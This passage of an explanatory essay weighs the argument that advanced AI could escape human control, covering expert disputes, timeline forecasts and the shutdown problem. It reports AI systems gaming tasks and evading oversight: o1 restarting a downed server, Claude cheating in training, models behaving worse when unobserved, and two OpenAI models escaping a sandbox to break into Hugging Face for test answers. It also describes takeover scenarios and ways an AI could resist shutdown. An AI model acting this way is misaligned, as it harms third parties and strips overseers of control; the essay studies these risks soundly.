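2. Those systems will act as agents that pursue goals.
3. Present training methods do not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
4. People will not notice and correct the difference in time.
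5. The result will be catastrophic.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. The fourth, for instance, is about whether people would correct an AI's goals in time if they had already built a very capable agent with the wrong ones. Moderate disagreements about each premise can therefore lead to very different overall estimates, which helps to explain why estimates of p(doom) vary so much. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it, arrives at a 59% chance of catastrophe. At 60% per premise, the result is about 8%, and at 40% it is 1%.

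The arithmetic illustrates the argument's logic but does not measure the risk. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and one of the argument's best-known critics, calls such probabilities "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Yudkowsky instead warns that a person can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into many steps and forgetting that the later steps become likelier once the earlier ones have happened. The total also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as a society gradually handing its decisions to obedient machines.

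Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of all five premises, and their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known defence of them. Few critics reject every premise. Most accept two or three and think the argument fails at a particular step.

### Premise 1: people will build systems more capable than themselves

The leading AI companies say they want to build AI that can do anything a human can do. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, argue in *The Problem* that progress will not stop there. When engineers automate a mental task, computers usually do it much better and faster than people eventually. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

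In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) expects an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His main evidence is that AI systems have improved predictably for a decade as developers added computing power and training tasks. AI also writes much of Anthropic's code already, so each generation speeds up work on the next.

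Pinker thinks that this way of talking rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. He spent much of autumn 2026 arguing about it with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI exterminates humanity. On 20 September Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and set out four arguments instead. The first is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In this view, intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals to dull humans to clever humans to superintelligence.

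Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He says later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just short of the human level. He also thinks mental abilities are more closely correlated than Pinker allows. Researchers have found such correlations in people, other primates and rats, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

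Alexander then reviews Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 did the sum easily, and an OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The record supports Alexander on the trend, but part of Pinker's argument still holds. A system that reasons far better than any biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, and Amodei concedes that the physical world may slow powerful AI down. This limit affects how quickly an AI could do harm more than whether people will build it. The argument for loss of control also doesn't require an all-knowing AI, only one that is better than people at the skills that decide a struggle over control, which probably include planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

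LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In October, he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, it mostly reproduces knowledge that people already have (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He wants a new kind of system that understands its surroundings and predicts what will happen next. His two exceptions are awkward for his argument because an AI would need skills in mathematics and software to improve other AIs and get past computer security.

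LeCun disputes how and when people will build very capable machines, and he founded AMI Labs to work on better ones himself. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, likewise says that superintelligence does not exist yet but presumably will eventually. The machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan is more dismissive. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and thinks talk of it harms young people and the development of the technology. He may be right, but that is not a reason to think progress would stop.

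### Premise 2: the systems will pursue goals

The argument depends on AI systems acting as agents that pursue goals. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but nobody fears it, because it isn't trying to achieve anything. In this debate, a system pursues a goal if it keeps steering towards an outcome and looks for another way when something blocks it. A chess program does this without consciousness or desire.

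Yudkowsky and Soares think companies will produce such systems because they are useful. Training rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks, and persistence helps with nearly all of them. Their book gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a server that was down because the testers had made a mistake. A less persistent program would have reported the fault. o1 found a way to start the server and got the answer it was looking for.

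Many critics accept that AI systems will be agents but see no reason why their goals should be dangerous. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that intelligence, the ability to find means to an end, is separate from a wish to dominate. In his view, humans have both because of evolution, but a machine that engineers design to be useful would have no reason to want power. LeCun has made a similar argument. The respondents in Field's survey who regarded AI as a controllable tool presumably reasoned along similar lines.

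The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and freedom from interference would help an AI with almost any long project. Hinton said in September 2026 that an AI's main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal people give it, not their well-being. Even without a malicious user, it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", according to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

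Amodei describes a more detailed version of this reply. Developers train a model on a great variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model might generalise from this, and either come to seek power for its own sake or learn to reason about each new task in a way that leads it to seek power as a means. It would then do the same in the real world, which it would treat as one more task.

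He doesn't find this convincing as a proof. The pessimists assume that an AI pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else from it, but the models Anthropic has studied have many humanlike motivations at once. Training can also teach a model how to do its work, so it doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further, arguing that the concept is too vague to have predicted anything about real systems.

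These objections weaken the step from having goals to seeking power. An accountant wants to finish the accounts and would find it easier with unlimited authority over the company, but few accountants try to seize it. The premise that advanced AI will have goals is modest, though, and Amodei accepts it. He expects models to become more coherent over long periods because people want them to do longer tasks. The risk then depends on which goals they have and what limits they stay within while pursuing them.

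### Premise 3: training does not reliably produce the intended goals

Engineers train an AI rather than writing its goals into its code. They start with a huge set of numbers, then repeatedly see how the model behaves and adjust the numbers to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely, an enormous number of times. Yudkowsky and Soares say developers grow an AI more than they build it, and Amodei makes the same comparison.

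Many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to get high ratings will act alike as long as helping earns high ratings. The game-playing system that went to the coin's old position is a small example of this problem, because it had learned to go to a place rather than to collect the coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection got our ancestors to eat energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness, not a desire to pass on their genes. When their descendants became clever enough, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a superintelligence might have preferences that led it to do what its developers wanted during training. Once it had more options, it would satisfy those preferences in ways nobody had foreseen. They think some mismatch of this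 kind is almost certain with present methods.

An older objection is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would understand what people meant. Pinker used it in *Enlightenment Now* against the story of an AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips because someone asked it for paperclips. It is a good objection to that story, but an AI could understand its developers' wishes perfectly and still not act on them, just as a person who learns that evolution selected for having children may decide not to have any.

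Amodei raises a more serious difficulty. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out to be wrong. A language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, and it picks up many humanlike characters, or "personas". Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than create a new goal. If so, evolution is a misleading comparison, because a developer who starts from an imitation of human characters may have much less left to do than the analogy suggests.

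Yet Amodei's own evidence also supports a weaker form of premise 3. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments. Claude could then cheat without thinking badly of itself. Both the problem and the solution would have been hard to predict.

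Critics call some of these experiments entrapment, saying that researchers create a situation that practically invites bad behaviour and then act surprised when it happens. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only in retrospect. The criticism does not fit the cheating experiment very well, because that experiment used Anthropic's real production environments.

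Amodei uses this to build what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimists' case. He argues that AI models develop strange behaviour for many reasons, that some of it will be persistent and some destructive, and that the destruction could be larger as models become more capable. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. He considers this kind of misalignment a real risk but denies that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable.

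Some safety researchers who agree with most of the essay think he dismisses the pessimists too easily. He associates them with "quasi-religious" thinking, although a person can reach a very high estimate of the risk by ordinary reasoning. Their main criticism is that he relies on the behaviour of present models while also predicting that much more capable ones will arrive soon. If AI takes over AI research, the field could make many years' progress in one. The resulting systems may pursue distant goals far more effectively, and their actions may be too complicated for people to judge even after long study. What researchers know about personas in 2026 might be of little use for understanding such systems. The critics think AI could help by improving safety methods along the way, but that this could easily fail.

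This criticism is persuasive against Amodei's reassurance, and it also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares. If present models are a poor guide to superintelligence, nobody, including people who expect the worst, can be very sure what goals it will have.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that AIs will have alien motivations, but argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that such an AI can still be safe if it follows instructions in the situations where it matters. Following instructions in those situations is a much weaker requirement than having perfect values. People could then use the AI's labour to make the next generation safer. However, the situation that matters most is one in which the AI really could take over, and developers can't test it in that situation beforehand.

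### Premise 4: people will not correct the problem in time

Engineers can usually find and fix faults in software, but Yudkowsky and Soares think developers of superintelligence will have to succeed on the first serious attempt. People can learn from an AI's mistakes while it is too weak to overpower them, but once it is strong enough, they may be unable to recover from even one. Their book compares the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can't reach if something breaks, and to running a nuclear reactor, where a small error can grow faster than the operators can react.

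All the leading AI companies test their models before release, but a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched can pass any number of tests. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of the company's tests as tests. In another experiment, researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, and it then behaved worse. Amodei concludes that this makes testing, which Anthropic depends on, much less certain.

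LeCun expects people to have plenty of time. He said in Seoul that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so a machine with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over humanity. According to 박, he also thinks that building AI is safer than building jet aircraft if suitable safety standards are in place, and that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect change to be slow enough for institutions to adapt.

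The comparison with jets can support either side. Aviation is extremely safe today partly because investigators studied the wreckage of earlier crashes. That method works when each failure is limited and the next aircraft is much like the last. If an AI failure were limited in the same way, LeCun would probably be right. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the damage would be limited, and people who expect AI to speed up AI research doubt that the next system would be much like the last.

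Another hope is that AI systems will keep each other in check, as people and countries do. Amodei gives three reasons to doubt this. Companies use similar training methods, so their systems might fail in the same way at the same time. The many copies running may also share only a few underlying models. And in some conflicts attack is easier than defence, so a few misaligned systems could do great damage even if most behaved well.

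Amodei is nevertheless fairly optimistic about premise 4, where he differs most from Yudkowsky and Soares. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document describing the values and character it wants the model to have. Its researchers then use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to try to check whether Claude has adopted those values. They can already identify tens of millions of features in the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. Amodei compares interpretability to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding the part that will fail next month. He also wants companies to monitor models in use and publish what goes wrong, and he supports laws requiring both. He worries most about the least careful companies, because one company's precautions do not protect people from another company's models.

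This programme could detect many faults that ordinary tests miss, but it may not keep up with advances in AI. Amodei says that commercial competition will make it increasingly hard to concentrate on these risks. Eight months after the essay, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic still had no plan for superintelligence. Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves, and people who agree about the rest of the argument can disagree about this premise solely because they expect different rates of progress.

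### Premise 5: the result would be catastrophic

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want matter and energy for its own purposes, and to see people as an obstacle or as competitors who might build a rival machine. They do not expect it to hate people. In the story in the middle of their book, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, gains influence over people and companies, and releases an engineered disease. They present this as one possibility among many. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) recounts a similar ending in *AI 2027*. A superintelligence waits until people trust it, cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Alexander puts the chance that AI drives humanity extinct between one in five and one in three.

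Bengio is more cautious. He told AFP that the destruction of humanity is "one extreme" that could become possible in the longer term if AI no longer needed people to act in the physical world (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). He added that an AI shutting down a banking system would already be very serious.

Marcus directs his main criticism at this premise. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over, and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how their motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human being. He has never seen anyone from the pessimists' camp do this with any sophistication. He considers the book by Yudkowsky and Soares the best attempt so far, but finds its extinction scenario weak and unconvincing. He thinks they underestimate humanity and know nothing about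 war, although they are in effect predicting the largest war in history. Pinker calls most of these scenarios "preposterous".

This point has some merit. Killing all humans is much harder than killing most of them, because people live on remote islands and in submarines, and they would fight back. The journalist Josh Marshall agrees in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that most of the alarmed AI developers know very little about the fields they expect the disaster to come from. Someone can be an expert in machine learning without knowing how an epidemic spreads or how an army keeps itself supplied.

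Yudkowsky and Soares argue that only a superintelligence could give a detailed account of how a superintelligence would defeat humans. In their analogy, a beginner playing chess against the best computer program can be confident that he will lose, even though he cannot say which moves will beat him. If he could foresee the winning plan, he would be as good as the program.

The answer is reasonable up to a point, but chess players begin with equal armies. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks can lose to a decent amateur, and people would start any conflict with AI holding all the factories, power stations and weapons. The outcome would therefore depend on how much an AI had acquired beforehand. Amodei thinks it could acquire a lot by taking over existing robots and vehicles or designing new ones. It might not even need them, because people routinely carry out instructions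 from someone they have never met. Companies and governments are also voluntarily giving AI access to important systems, which reduces people's initial advantage each year.

Marcus's objection is also narrower than premise 5, because it concerns only annihilation, and permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe too. If an AI left most people alive but permanently controlled the economy and the weapons, the drones and submarines would be irrelevant. Marcus would presumably ask for an account of that scenario as well, but it would be easier to give, since human dictators have done something similar on a smaller scale.

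Marcus also objects to the warnings themselves. Whenever somebody says that AI will kill everyone, he writes, investors give the AI companies billions more. Others go further and call the warnings a marketing trick. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere. Marcus could still be right that it has helped the companies raise money, but neither point makes any of the five premises more or less likely.

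The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. Robbins points out that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, and that neither wants to ban it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was evaluating on a cybersecurity test left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. They were trying to get the answers to the test, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased research model. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it by itself and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own test until days later. It then deactivated the research model,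 encrypted it and restricted access to it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes. A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside. On this view, OpenAI built a poor sandbox, and the remedy is a better one. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, also sees the incident as a failure of containment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity* that Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wants society to tolerate no such incidents, but says that developers can contain AI agents and that the technology is "completely in our control".

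Amodei regards the incident as an early sign of worse to come. Bengio agrees that it points to a larger problem. In the AFP interview published in The Korea Times, he called this kind of autonomous action the central threat and warned of agents that can get through any company's defences.

The two readings explain different parts of the incident. A leaky sandbox explains how the models got out, but not why they then stole from another company. A well-behaved employee who found the examiner's office unlocked would not go in and copy the answers. But LeCun is right that better containment would have prevented this particular break-in, even if the models had the same inclinations.

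The incident bears most directly on premise 2, because the models pursued an outcome by themselves through a series of obstacles. It also supports a fairly mild form of premise 3, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' skill and the models went after the score. This looks like excessive devotion to their task, much as Hinton describes. It gives no sign of the alien preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and cheating on a test does not show that the models want to overthrow human control.

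The evidence on premise 4 is mixed. People noticed and stopped the models before they did anything irreversible. But the victim noticed first, and the developer, which had the best view of the models, took days longer to realise that the models were responsible. An agent that had hidden its activity better or chosen a less alert target might have had more time. Several outside safety experts told Fortune that the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. At the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode had crossed that threshold.

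The incident gives premise 1 only limited support, because models can be good at breaking into computers without being generally more capable than people. It provides almost no evidence about premise 5, since nobody died and stealing the answers to a test is far less extreme than attacking a civilisation.

If LeCun is right that containment was the whole problem, such incidents should become rarer as companies fix their sandboxes, even as the models improve. If Amodei is right, better models will keep finding openings that their developers missed, and the consequences will grow as the models become more capable.

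## When experts expect the danger

A forecast of when AI becomes dangerous can refer to when AGI arrives, when AI systems do most of the work of AI research, or when people could lose control. These dates may be years apart. AI research doesn't require physical work, so companies could automate it long before any machine can do a plumber's job, which some definitions of AGI require. People might lose control soon after research is automated, decades later, or never.

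Loss of control is also the hardest of these events to assign a date to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from a takeover that everybody can see. People could pass the point of no return without noticing.

### Current forecasts

The AGI forecast in the table below comes from the safety leaders who answered a February 2026 survey. They counted an AI as AGI if it could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used it.

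Most of the forecasts for automated research come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast an "automated coder", which is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher". A company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.

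| Milestone | Forecast | Forecaster | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 | Safety leaders (medians) | February 2026 |
| Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 | Daniel Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | Mowshowitz | November 2026 |
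| AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 |
| Point of no return | Possible in 2027, but unlikely | Mowshowitz | November 2026 |
| AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months | Paul Christiano, as Mowshowitz reports | November 2026 |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The safety leaders answered nine months before the evidence that shortened many forecasts in November. Some said they gave later dates because of manual work, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

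A single date does not show how unsure the forecasters are. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. Lifland's corresponding years were 2028 and 2165.

Most of the LEAP experts expect a smaller AI-driven disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. In mid-2026, the median expert estimated that if this happens by 2050, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts most often expected the disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, either of which could happen without anyone losing control of AI.

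Machine learning researchers gave much later dates in older surveys. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. The 2023 respondents gave 2116 for the automation of every occupation, although a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job. The gap suggests that few of them had a settled timetable.

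Most forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The most dramatic scenario, *AI 2027*, also overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

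### What a time horizon measures

Many short forecasts rely on measurements by METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of roughly this form:

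p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* controls how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them faster. A model's chance of success also varies between such tasks; it is not 50% on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

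In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so if the trend holds, they will reach about 270 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

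That is much faster than the long-run trend, but it may not be a new acceleration. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about three months for the period since 2024. The November figure uses different tasks, so it is not exactly comparable with the January figures.

The length of the horizon is less certain than its growth rate. As of January, METR had measured how long humans take on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

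In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) shows how hard it is to judge progress from these figures. In January, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, one model had reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is close to her original forecast, although the tasks were harder.

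Equal jumps on the chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people half an hour. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The largest gap in the measurement is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can usually score them. Most jobs involve other people and vague goals. METR also compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because an employee who knows the project would be faster.

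METR has begun to test judgement directly. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing what to research next requires this kind of judgement, so a model could have a very long time horizon and still need people to direct it.

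To turn a horizon into a date for automated research, forecasters must also guess how long a horizon is needed. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough, and began to rely more on how much AI speeds up engineers.

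### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence that changed most minds in November came from inside Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The speedup could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

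Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, but he thinks data on unreleased models rule this out. He also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they just found what they were looking for.

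Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of progress, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

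On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had. But Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Its statement to investors is therefore partly a forecast and shouldn't count as a second measurement alongside METR's.

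In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the real research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

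Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from METR's assessment in several ways, and most of their methods predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Several of the methods use the same Anthropic data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer. They were right to change their minds, but after such a large error over three months, the model may also be wrong about the next twelve.

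### The case for longer timelines

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared estimates based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach that reliability only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

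The comparison makes models look worse at an 80% success rate than at 50%. If some of the tasks that researchers hand to an agent are impossible, a model may never reach 80%, however good it is. OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of very roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. That gap is large, but at METR's rate of growth it delays a given level of ability by only about a year. So the case for a much longer delay depends on Naam's claim that real-world ability grows more slowly, and he has only a few months of data for that.

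LeCun has a more basic objection, that language models are the wrong kind of system. In talks in 2023 he argued that their errors compound. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 tokens, that chance is less than one in 20,000. The argument is now outdated. Agents complete tasks that would take a person a full day, because they can notice and correct many of their mistakes.

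LeCun's current position, that AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge outside mathematics and software development, has held up better. In those two fields, a computer can check answers, so developers can train a model on millions of checked attempts. METR's tests of judgement partly support him, but they don't show how long AI's judgement will remain weak.

The title of Marcus's 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was wrong as a forecast. GPT-4 came out a year later with a time horizon of about four minutes, and the best public models now have horizons hundreds of times longer. His view that language models *alone* will not lead to AGI is harder to test, because the leading systems now also run code and use other tools. Marcus has argued that this vindicates his call for hybrid systems. He may have a point about the design, but that gives little reason to expect AGI later.

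Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on adoption. A company may take years to reorganise its work around a new technology, as factories did with electric motors, and hospitals and courts have good reasons to be slower still. This is a strong argument against expecting AI to transform the whole economy as soon as it can. It also suggests that society would have some time before it depended on AI too heavily to take back control.

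The argument from slow adoption is much weaker for AI research. A developer can use a new model internally as soon as training ends, without having to persuade customers or satisfy a regulator. The median researcher at OpenAI was already using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October. If the main danger is automated research or an escape from a developer's servers, slow adoption elsewhere may not delay it much.

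### How timing affects estimates of risk

Different timelines can produce very different estimates of p(doom) even when people agree about everything else. If only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, and the catastrophe would follow soon after, the probability over ten years is:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence within ten years) × P(catastrophe if people build it)

Suppose two researchers both think superintelligence would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. One thinks there is an 80% chance it will arrive within ten years and reports a risk of 24%. The other thinks there is a 20% chance and reports 6%. They agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be and disagree only about how soon it will arrive. If the question had no deadline and both expected people to build superintelligence eventually, both would answer about 30%.

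Timing can also change the 30% itself. If the researcher with the longer timeline expects the extra years to produce better safety methods, he might lower it to 15%, which would reduce his ten-year estimate to 3%. The LEAP experts reasoned similarly when they gave a higher risk for rapid progress than for slow progress.

But timing explains little of the disagreement. Half of the safety leaders surveyed in February expected AGI between 2031 and 2036, yet the group's estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment ran from 5% to 95%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in their dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

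LeCun has combined a fairly short timeline with a very low estimate of risk. In 2024 he said that human-level AI might arrive within a decade if new approaches worked, but he put the danger below 1% because he trusts engineers to control it. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell expected superhuman AI later than many of his colleagues did, but thought the danger serious enough to start work at once. He argued that if astronomers saw an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act.

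Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same outcome whether superintelligence comes in 2028 or 2060. A later date would change their minds only if people used the time to find much better methods.

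## Why an AI system might resist being switched off

A common objection to the argument for loss of control is that people can always turn a misbehaving system off, and 35% of respondents in Field's survey agreed. This is true of most software. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero has no information about the possibility of being shut down and no way to prevent it, so whether it keeps running depends only on what people want.

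A more capable agent might know about its off switch and be able to avoid being shut down, for example by disabling the switch, copying itself to another server, or persuading its operators to leave it running. Whether people could shut it down would then depend partly on its goals. The difficulty of designing an agent that does useful work without resisting shutdown is known as the shutdown problem.

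### The argument from instrumental convergence

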